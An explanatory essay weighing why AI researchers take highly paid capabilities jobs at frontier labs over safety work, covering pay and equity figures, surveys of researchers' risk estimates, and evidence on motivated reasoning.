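# Why people choose well-paid AI capabilities work over AI safety work: selfishness, short-sightedness or ordinary incentives

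## What choice do AI researchers face, and what are the rival explanations of it?

People who can build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can choose between capabilities work and safety work. *Capabilities work* is research or engineering that mainly makes AI systems more powerful or useful. *Safety work* is research, engineering or policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including alignment research, which aims to make systems do what people intend. Many people who could do either choose very well-paid capabilities jobs at *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

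The choice puzzles outsiders because some people inside the labs say that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies care more about beating each other than about safety, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted his statement that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Researchers often express such a belief as *P(doom)*, a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys the future of the human species, and announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

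Critics say it is selfish or stupid for researchers to build AI that they think is very dangerous. Others answer that ordinary pay, status and a moderate concern for other people are enough to explain the choice.

### One job of each kind, and work that is both

Anthropic hires for both capabilities and safety work, so its job advertisements allow a comparison within one company. A *Research Engineer, Pre-training* at Anthropic helps develop the next generation of large language models. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. The advertisement's sample projects include comparing how efficiently different model designs use computing power and spreading one training run over thousands of chips. Success at either gives the company a stronger model for the same money, so this is clearly capabilities work.

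A researcher in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role runs experiments on the risks from powerful future systems. One project is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measure how well they succeed. Another topic is "scalable oversight", which means finding ways to keep a model honest and helpful once it surpasses the people who check its work.

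Even these two advertisements overlap. The pretraining team wants candidates with "ambitious goals for AI safety", and the alignment team wants to build a system that speeds up alignment research, which would be a capable AI researcher of a kind. Other jobs fall between capabilities and safety work. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* advertises a job training models to show better moral reasoning, honesty and good character, and customers presumably like honest models too.

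The best-documented case of work that served both safety and capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word of web text, often made up facts, produced abuse or failed to follow the user's instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used feedback from 40 contractors to try to correct this. The contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model on new prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward, to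 make the preferred kinds of answer more likely.

The result, InstructGPT, was safer by several measures. On a standard test, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, though it was no better on tests of bias. It was also a much better product. The contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which would have pleased even an engineer with no interest in safety.

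People whose main concern is catastrophic risk disagree about whether such work lowers it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts RLHF as an alignment technique that has helped people control models, but adds that it has arguably sped up the whole field and so left less time to deal with the dangers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023), who co-wrote the paper, stands by his reasons for working on the method from 2017 to 2020 but denies that all research on it is automatically good. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers as a group do not view capabilities and alignment research as mutually exclusive.

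The choice is hard to explain partly because the two categories overlap. Capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its purpose, so one job can be both. The InstructGPT team meant to make models safer, and its work made them far more useful. Someone who wants a well-paid job and a clear conscience can therefore often describe the job as safety work, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether the description is sincere.

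### Four options

"Money or safety" is too simple a name for the choice, because a researcher has at least four places to go.

- **Capabilities work at a frontier lab.** Most jobs at the labs push in this direction. 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of them speed up progress towards very powerful AI, and includes sales, fundraising and personnel work, since these make the company more successful.
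- **Safety work at a frontier lab.** Besides alignment research this covers information security (keeping thieves from copying a model) and the rules a company sets itself for releasing new systems. Staff get access to the strongest models and to computing power that outsiders lack.
- **Safety work outside the labs.** The employers are government institutes, nonprofit research groups, think tanks and universities. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the team in Built In's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listing assesses the risk that people lose control of AI systems already in use.
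- **Work unrelated to AI.** A good engineer can write software for a bank or a hospital.

The last option is more important than it may seem, because someone who thinks capabilities work is harmful can stop doing it without any talent for safety research, and often without becoming poor. Someone who believes this and stays has therefore declined both to help reduce the danger and to stop adding to it. Many people think the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it. For them, staying in capabilities work needs more of a defence than never having taken up safety work.

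Money also affects the choice between staying at an AI company and leaving. Anthropic's pay packages for both the pretraining job and the alignment job include *equity*, meaning company shares or rights to them. Employees own this equity only once it *vests*, after they have stayed for a set time. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any equity vests and that he left after four, though he still held OpenAI equity from his earlier job. Companies often arrange pay to reward staying, at least for the first few years, a practice known as "golden handcuffs". 80,000 Hours reports that some people leave later than they think they should as a result.

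A safety researcher with equity in a lab grows richer when the lab does well, just as its engineers do. Findings that delay a product may lower the value of the researcher's shares. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict of interest in the discussion under his post and said he planned to accept the equity for now. He gave weight to what he could donate, his own security and freedom, and helping his family.

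The salaries support the same conclusion. The advertised range for the alignment job was $350,000 to $500,000 in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* offered $350,000 to $850,000 some months later. AISI has advertised for research scientists at total packages of £105,000 to £135,000. On these figures, a person can do safety work at a lab and still become wealthy, and may lose more money by leaving the lab than by choosing safety work there. The slogan therefore conflates the decision whether to work at a lab with the decision about what to do there.

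### Three explanations

Why, then, do so many people take the capabilities job? It helps to write the choice as a comparison. Let *b* be everything the person gains from the capabilities job over the best alternative, in pay, status and interest, put in money terms. Let *p* be the amount by which taking the alternative would lower the probability of catastrophe. Let *s* be the value the person places on their own survival, and *o* the value they place on the survival of everyone else. Someone who weighed only these things would take the capabilities job when

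b > p × (s + o).

P(doom) is not a term in this expression and only limits how large *p* can be, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. A researcher may sincerely believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that their own career changes that figure by one part in ten million. Voicing alarm about AI is therefore logically compatible with taking a capabilities job, and more than one explanation can account for someone doing both.

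The **selfishness** explanation is that *o* is unusually small. The person sees the harm to others clearly enough but gives it little weight. "Unusually" means compared with other people, because nearly everyone cares less about strangers than about themselves. If any such preference counted as selfish, people in every occupation would be selfish, and selfishness would explain nothing particular about AI.

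**Short-sightedness** explains the choice as a mistake by someone whose values may be perfectly good. They may underestimate the danger or their own influence on it, so that *p* is too low. They may also misjudge their own interest by taking the money now and overlooking that a catastrophe would kill them too.

The **ordinary incentives** explanation is that someone with normal values, facing the same pay and having as little personal influence, would make the same choice. "Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers?", a 2023 post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is an early statement of this view. It argues, partly from a calculation of what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, that a researcher of average altruism may well prefer capabilities work. It treats the result as a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each person gains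 by an act that leaves everyone worse off when all do it.

The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect.

| | Beliefs | Response to pay | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Recognises the danger to others; P(doom) may be high | Follows the money, and gives up almost nothing for the sake of strangers | Better pay elsewhere, or a personal penalty |
| Short-sightedness | Underrates the risk, or their own stake in it | Responds to pay, but would accept less after seeing the stakes correctly | Better evidence or more reflection, with pay unchanged |
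| Ordinary incentives | P(doom) may be high or low; thinks their own influence small, and is right | Gives up some pay for safety work, within limits | A smaller pay gap, more influence per person, or a rule that binds everyone |

Some of these expectations are much better than others at distinguishing between the explanations. Every row of the table allows for researchers responding to pay, so finding that they do tells us very little about which explanation is right. Money and status can also attract people to safety work. Agarwalla (2023), in *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers*, worried that good salaries, generous funders and the admiration of peers were drawing members of the effective altruism movement into AI safety whether or not it suited them. If so, some people in safety jobs are also there for ordinary reasons, and their choice is weak evidence that they are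 more virtuous than people who work on capabilities.

The amount of pay a researcher would give up to do safety work is more revealing. Economists call the pay that people forgo for a job they value a *compensating differential*. A thoroughly selfish researcher would forgo none for the sake of strangers, and would forgo some for their own survival only if they expected safety work to protect it. A person of ordinary values would accept a moderate cut but not a ruinous one. Some evidence suggests that concern for others affects how people think about careers. *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers* (Law, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) links an even-handed concern for future generations to interest in such careers. But people can be interested in a career without taking a pay cut, and the link fits both selfishness and ordinary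 incentives, because under either explanation people who care more about others would be more willing to choose safety work.

Researchers' beliefs about AI risk help show whether short-sightedness explains their choice. A researcher who gives a high P(doom) and continues capabilities work has not underrated the general risk, so anyone who calls the choice a mistake must argue that it is bad for the researcher. A low P(doom) is harder to interpret. It may be correct, in which case the person has simply taken a good job. It may be an honest error. Or it may come from *motivated reasoning*, in which people reach a conclusion because it suits them while believing they have weighed the evidence fairly. In that case, the salary helped to produce the mistaken belief, and new evidence may do little to change it as long as the salary continues.

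Support for rules that bind everyone does not settle whether a person is selfish or has ordinary values. A person with ordinary values might well refuse to give up a career alone but vote for a law that slowed every lab at once, because the law would greatly reduce the risk for the same personal sacrifice. A selfish person who feared death enough would also vote for it.

Different explanations can fit different people. A large lab can employ some people who do not care about the risk, some who have not thought about it, and many who care moderately but have financial obligations such as a mortgage. The explanation that fits one person can also change over a career, and two can apply at once. None of them fits people who take the job because they think their work at the lab lowers the risk. By their estimate *p* is negative, and they would take the job even if it paid no better than the alternative.

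## How much more does capabilities work pay?

Pay is easier to quantify than the rest of *b*, the total gain from taking the capabilities job. The difference in pay depends heavily on the alternative job. A capabilities researcher may earn little more than a safety researcher at the same lab, but several times as much as one at a government institute. Most of that larger gap comes from equity, which is the hardest part of pay to value.

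### OpenAI's average and Meta's offers

In 2025 OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of about 4,000. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that the Wall Street Journal took this from figures the company had shared with investors. The newspaper compared OpenAI with 18 other large technology companies shortly before their initial public offerings (IPOs), when a company first sells shares to the public. OpenAI's average was 34 times the usual level, which implies a usual level of about $44,000, and seven times what Google paid in 2003, after adjusting for inflation.

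A few huge grants can pull an average like this far above what a typical engineer receives. Suppose that 200 of the 4,000 employees received $15 million each. They would take half of the $6 billion total, and the other 3,800 would average less than $800,000. The average also mixes different jobs. Wilkins (2025), in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, presumes that it covers account managers as well as engineers and researchers, but probably not the cleaners and guards whom OpenAI hires through contractors. OpenAI also employs safety researchers, so the average measures pay at OpenAI more than pay for capabilities work.

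The $1.5 million is also a value on paper. Companies estimate what shares are worth when they grant them, and the price can fall before employees sell. Employees typically earn the shares over several years, pay tax on them and then need a buyer. OpenAI has removed one obstacle by ending its rule that staff must work six months before any equity vests.

The largest reported offers came from Meta in 2025. According to Jacobs, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg offered some senior AI researchers and executives several hundred million dollars each, and a very few of them up to $1 billion. These figures describe private negotiations, so they are less reliable than company accounts, and they concern very few people. But Meta's recruiting also affected others. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, and OpenAI responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

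### Early grants at Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it had promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17.

The listing documents show how much early grants had grown in value. Many employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, usually a share's estimated value on the day of the grant. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives the option prices for several executives, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) gives the price at which shareholders, including staff, could sell in April 2026.

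| Date | Price of one share | Growth by the IPO, at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.30 (option price) | 64 times |
| June 2025 | $2.38 (option price) | 35 times |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 (estimated value) | 4.7 times |
| April 2026 | $25.91 (sale price) | 3.2 times |

An employee with 100,000 options at the 2024 price could pay $130,000 for shares worth $8.3 million at the IPO. People who joined earlier did even better. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) calculated that $100,000 of Anthropic stock from 2023 was worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026. That figure ignores limits on sales and dilution from newly issued shares.

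Nobody who joins now can expect the same gains, because Anthropic would have to be worth about $70 trillion for a share bought at the IPO to grow 64-fold. The past gains are also a poor guide to why early employees joined, since those employees could not have known that the company would do so well.

The average holding is enormous, but misleading in the same way as OpenAI's. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) valued all outstanding options and stock awards at $83 each, divided the total by the 5,300 staff and got nearly $44 million per person. This ignores what employees must pay to use their options, though subtracting that would lower the average by only about $1 million. A more serious problem is that it includes unvested equity, and in June 2026 only about half the value of the outstanding options had vested.

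The equity is also distributed very unevenly. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports estimates by Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 5,100 employees held equity worth more than $1 million, about 2,800 held more than $10 million, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. On these figures, the median employee would have a little over $10 million, roughly a quarter of the average. These are outside estimates, since Anthropic has not published what each employee holds.

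### When staff can sell

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so someone with $10 million of vested shares could have made about $1 million in cash that day, before tax. Employees can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results, early in 2027.

After those two openings, most staff will have to sell through a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They can set up a plan only in a five-day period around the quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. The co-founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

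Some employees had already sold shares. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, up to $2 million per person, as The Decoder reported in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The April 2026 sale was much larger and totalled about $4.66 billion.

These rules delay the money, but they do not force anyone to stay, because former employees can also sell on a staged timetable. The incentive to stay comes from vesting. Most of Anthropic's stock awards vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), so an employee who resigns after two years would usually keep the vested half and lose the rest. For someone deciding whether to leave, *b* should include unvested shares and future pay, but not vested shares.

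OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive, said in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest at $1.4 trillion. Until OpenAI goes public, its staff depend largely on sales that the company arranges or permits to turn their shares into cash, and a lower valuation makes those shares worth less.

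### Inside and outside the labs

Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that its safety and capabilities staff earn similar amounts. The salary ranges for its alignment and pretraining jobs start at the same figure. The pretraining range goes much higher, but it may include more senior people, and Anthropic advertised that job some months later, when pay may have risen generally.

Estimates of employees' wealth suggest that only about 200 of Anthropic's staff hold less than $1 million in equity, so safety researchers very probably share in the gains. The date of joining also seems to matter a great deal. *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, from IBTimes UK, reports that Andrew Benson told CNN in an interview about the listing that being early mattered more than being senior. For example, if an alignment researcher received $100,000 of stock at the 2024 price, it would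 be worth about $6.4 million at the IPO, while the same amount given to a pretraining engineer at the late 2025 price would be worth about $470,000. That difference is far bigger than the one between their salary ranges.

None of this proves that the two groups receive equal grants. Managers may well give more stock to the engineers rivals most want to hire. But any such difference is probably small compared with the pay gap between the labs and everyone else.

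The UK AI Security Institute offers packages worth roughly $140,000 to $180,000 a year. Anthropic's pretraining salaries are between $170,000 and $710,000 a year higher, before equity. Part of this gap is due to British public-sector pay rather than safety work.

Equity makes the gap much wider. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That figure understates total pay because Anthropic did not count the cost of its restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees who meet certain conditions, until it went public. Staff get no shares at government institutes or at nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

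The labs already paid more than outside organisations before the recent boom. In 2023 Agarwalla wrote that junior jobs in the causes favoured by effective altruists sometimes paid within 30% of what companies offered, but made an exception for some technical AI safety jobs. In a reply to the post, Ryan Carey listed higher salaries among the incentives to work at a capabilities company rather than outside one. Both writers were giving personal impressions, and they wrote before Anthropic's equity became so valuable. A newcomer may also need to complete a training programme such as MATS, or live on a temporary grant, before finding a permanent safety job.

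| Option | Pay | Equity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work at a frontier lab | Anthropic pretraining engineer: $350,000 to $850,000 | Yes. OpenAI's average for all staff was about $1.5 million in 2025 | 2026 |
| Safety work at a frontier lab | Anthropic alignment researcher: $350,000 to $500,000 | Yes. OpenAI's average includes its safety staff | March 2026 |
| Safety work outside the labs | UK AI Security Institute research scientist: £105,000 to £135,000 | None | Undated advertisement |
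| Work unrelated to AI | Depends on the employer | About $44,000 a year at a typical technology company shortly before its IPO | Average over 25 years, in 2025 dollars |

A researcher already at a lab may lose little or no pay by moving from capabilities to safety work there. Moving to an outside safety organisation could easily cost them more than $1 million a year. Leaving AI for an ordinary technology company could mean giving up most of their equity pay, so simply stopping capabilities work can be expensive too.

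### Rewards other than money

Researchers also want things besides salary. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* lists computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to work in one's own way, and adds that status and ideology matter as much as money.

Computing power is the clearest example of something AI companies can offer researchers that no university can come close to matching. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anyone who wants to study how the largest models behave, whether out of curiosity or concern about safety, has only a few possible employers.

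Labs also offer influence, much of it informal. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters. The co-founders control just over half the votes on general shareholder business, so other employees cannot outvote them. An engineer is more likely to affect the company through daily decisions about how to train and test a model.

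Interesting work can matter more than a senior position. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, gave up that role in the summer of 2026, saying that it had affected her health and that she wanted a more focused job. According to Exame, she was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI pays very well, so her move does not show that she was indifferent to money. When several labs can all make a person rich, that person may choose between them based on the work.

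Either kind of work can bring status, depending on whose opinion a person cares about. Many researchers at the labs believe they are reshaping the world economy, and their colleagues presumably admire them for it. Among effective altruists, as Agarwalla observed, safety careers are the prestigious ones, and they also bring access to prominent thinkers and large donors. The respect of friends in the movement may make up for some of the lost pay, but an engineer who has never met an effective altruist doesn't get that benefit.

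A lab can also offer the feeling of doing good. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and the company matches its employees' charitable pledges. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company donates three dollars for each dollar they give. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. This matching makes the equity more attractive to someone who cares about strangers, but it also makes motives harder to judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that new staff are coming for the money rather than the mission.

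Some researchers also believe they have little time left to earn so much. Exame reports that they fear losing bargaining power as AI systems take over part of the work of building new models. If they are right, someone who spends a few years on safety work elsewhere before joining a lab could miss the high pay altogether.

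## Do people who do capabilities work believe it is dangerous, and does pay shape what they believe?

The charge of selfishness applies only to people who believe the work is dangerous and do it anyway. An engineer who thinks AI is safe may be badly mistaken, but isn't knowingly risking other people's lives for a salary. There appears to be no good public survey of what frontier lab staff believe, so the evidence has to come from surveys of AI researchers in general and from statements by individual lab employees.

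### What AI researchers tell surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its report on the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in a leading journal or at one of five leading conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

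The best-known question is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) takes this wording from the 2023 survey, whose results Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
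| People in the survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, combining three wordings |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that much.

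Researchers also disagree widely. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. The spread also means that a randomly chosen AI researcher may equally well think the danger is grave or negligible.

The figures are rough impressions at best. "Severe disempowerment" covers futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, so someone who answers 10% may put the chance of everyone dying much lower. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a great deal. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave 2042 as the year by which this was as likely as not. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the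 median answer was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and the people who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

It is also unclear whether the people who answer are typical. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, declined to take part and told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the way AI Impacts framed its questions promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful could be more hopeful or more frightened than average, so nobody knows whether the low response rate raises or lowers the risk estimates.

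The survey's biggest weakness as evidence about lab staff is that most published researchers don't work at a frontier lab. The people who ran it think it probably under-represents frontier lab researchers, because the labs publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts drew its sample. An academic who studies medical image recognition, for example, has no lab equity and may never have considered a lab job.

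Some researchers who see a serious risk from AI still do not want to slow down. AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So 63% did not favour slowing down, while 51% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If similar people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents belonged to both groups, because the two shares add up to 114%. Some of them may believe that building AI quickly is good for other people despite the risk, because they expect it to save many lives or think that a slowdown would leave worse people in the lead.

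Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The answers show the same mixture of alarm and hope, but the poll is too small and its questions too different to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

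### What people at the labs say

Public statements from inside the labs are far more alarming than the survey medians. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and the labs do not slow down together.

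These estimates are a poor guide to what a typical capabilities engineer thinks. Hubinger, whom critics quote to show that "the people building AI" expect disaster, does safety work. People who find AI frightening are presumably more likely both to choose safety work and to speak out.

Coxon is a better witness, because he worked on pretraining and has been employed by both OpenAI and Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his statement that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, "the stakes are well-understood", but the staff are racing to get there first. If he is right, short-sightedness explains OpenAI's staff better, while Anthropic's staff know the danger and continue for some other reason, perhaps selfishness, ordinary incentives or a belief that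 their own lab should win. But this is one person's impression of thousands of colleagues, and Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and was explaining why he had quit.

The closest thing to systematic evidence from the labs is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and then improve themselves ever faster. Many in the field consider this the most urgent risk, but the researchers disagreed about how dangerous it was, when it might happen and whether it was possible. The sample is too small and mixed to show what share of a lab's engineers are worried, but the disagreement makes it unlikely that everyone at the labs secretly agrees about the danger.

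### Stating a risk without feeling it

Some people state a high P(doom) and still do capabilities work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is too simple to say that these people understand the danger and accept it for the money. They give an alternative explanation in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that ordinary incentives partly explain why people work on AI capabilities. Elon Musk, for example, said in 2025 that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that even if it turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe other causes matter more for most people at the labs.

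One of these is that the field has got used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%, and stressed that this left a 75% to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Even his lower figure is 10,000 times what a bridge engineer would accept, and the accident would be far worse. People who hear colleagues discuss such numbers casually may stop finding them shocking.

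Habitual optimism makes this worse. People who found companies tend to be those who overestimate their chances of success. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the lab leaders to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about specific faults in the plan, and estimates a 20% chance of running into trouble. They think someone who gives such a number can't deny the risk but wants to reassure people. If they are right, even the labs' alarming estimates are too low.

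Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many people say AI is dangerous without really believing it. What someone says in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ. Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares see in this remark what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", because they would expect someone who truly believed their friends and their friends' children would die to show grief or horror and be desperate to prevent it.

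If they are right, people don't act on the P(doom) they state. Someone might say 20% in an interview and then weigh a job offer as if the risk were close to zero. That person would be making a mistake rather than knowingly sacrificing other people, but the mistake would be hard to correct with evidence, because the person already accepts the evidence.

This account is plausible but rests mostly on anecdotes, and Yudkowsky and Soares present as a guess the idea that people believe in the danger without feeling it. Talking calmly about the danger is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in it. Many people accept that a nuclear war could kill them and still go to work cheerfully, partly because constant dread is unbearable and does no good. Acting against the risk only when reminded of it would be a stronger sign that someone believes in it without feeling it.

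Survey results are consistent with the idea that researchers believe AI is dangerous without feeling that it is, but they don't confirm it. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Researchers may give a figure of 10% when a survey asks for one and rarely think about the risk otherwise. But that study and the AI Impacts survey had different respondents, and someone can take a remote catastrophe seriously while worrying more about a nearer problem. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. About half of respondents also put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so those who report a high risk may largely be the same people who worry about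 it.

A few people believe the danger is real but don't regard it as a disaster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone and took humanity's place. In the comparison between *b* and *p* × (*s* + *o*), Sutton might place a low value on human survival, including his own, because of an unusual view about what matters, which is alarming but not selfish.

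### How an interest can colour a belief

Capabilities workers' low estimates of the risk may reflect motivated reasoning. Experiments show that honest people can engage in motivated reasoning, and that it depends on when they learn which conclusion benefits them.

In a well-known example, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) paired participants as the two sides in a lawsuit, based on a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same file. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small reward for accuracy, and then the two tried to agree on a settlement. They were bargaining over real money, and delay cost them both.

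Some pairs learned who would play which side before they read the file, and others only afterwards. The motorcyclists' guesses about the judge's award exceeded the drivers' guesses by about $18,500 on average when people knew their side first, and by about $6,900 when they learned it later. Of the pairs who knew their sides first, 28% did not settle, compared with 6% of the others. Everyone had the same facts and the same reward for guessing correctly. Knowing in advance which outcome would benefit them seems to have changed how people read the evidence, and it cost them money.

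*Bribing the Self*, by Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), tests the idea in a setting closer to a career decision. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and could earn a bonus by recommending a particular one. Some heard about the bonus before assessing the investments and others afterwards. Those who heard beforehand were more likely to recommend the investment that earned them the bonus. Simple greed cannot explain this difference, since both groups could earn the bonus. A likelier explanation is that people found it easier to persuade themselves that the profitable advice was good advice if they learned of the bonus before forming an opinion.

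Most people who join a frontier lab now resemble the advisers who heard about the bonus first, because they know the labs pay extremely well before they have thought hard about whether AI is dangerous. A person who studied the risk for years before receiving an offer is in a better position, but the salary can still influence how they treat new evidence.

Researchers' own lives are at stake if AI is dangerous, but one researcher's opinion has hardly any effect on whether AI kills them. A researcher who wrongly believes the work is safe is therefore hardly any worse off for the mistake, and correcting it might mean losing a very well-paid job. One would expect people in this position to fool themselves.

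The experiments are limited because they lasted only minutes or hours, the stakes were small, and the participants had no reputation as experts to protect. Nobody has shown by experiment that equity lowers a person's estimate of AI risk. The results show that self-interest can bias how people read ambiguous evidence, and the evidence about future AI is very ambiguous, but they aren't enough to estimate how large the effect is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

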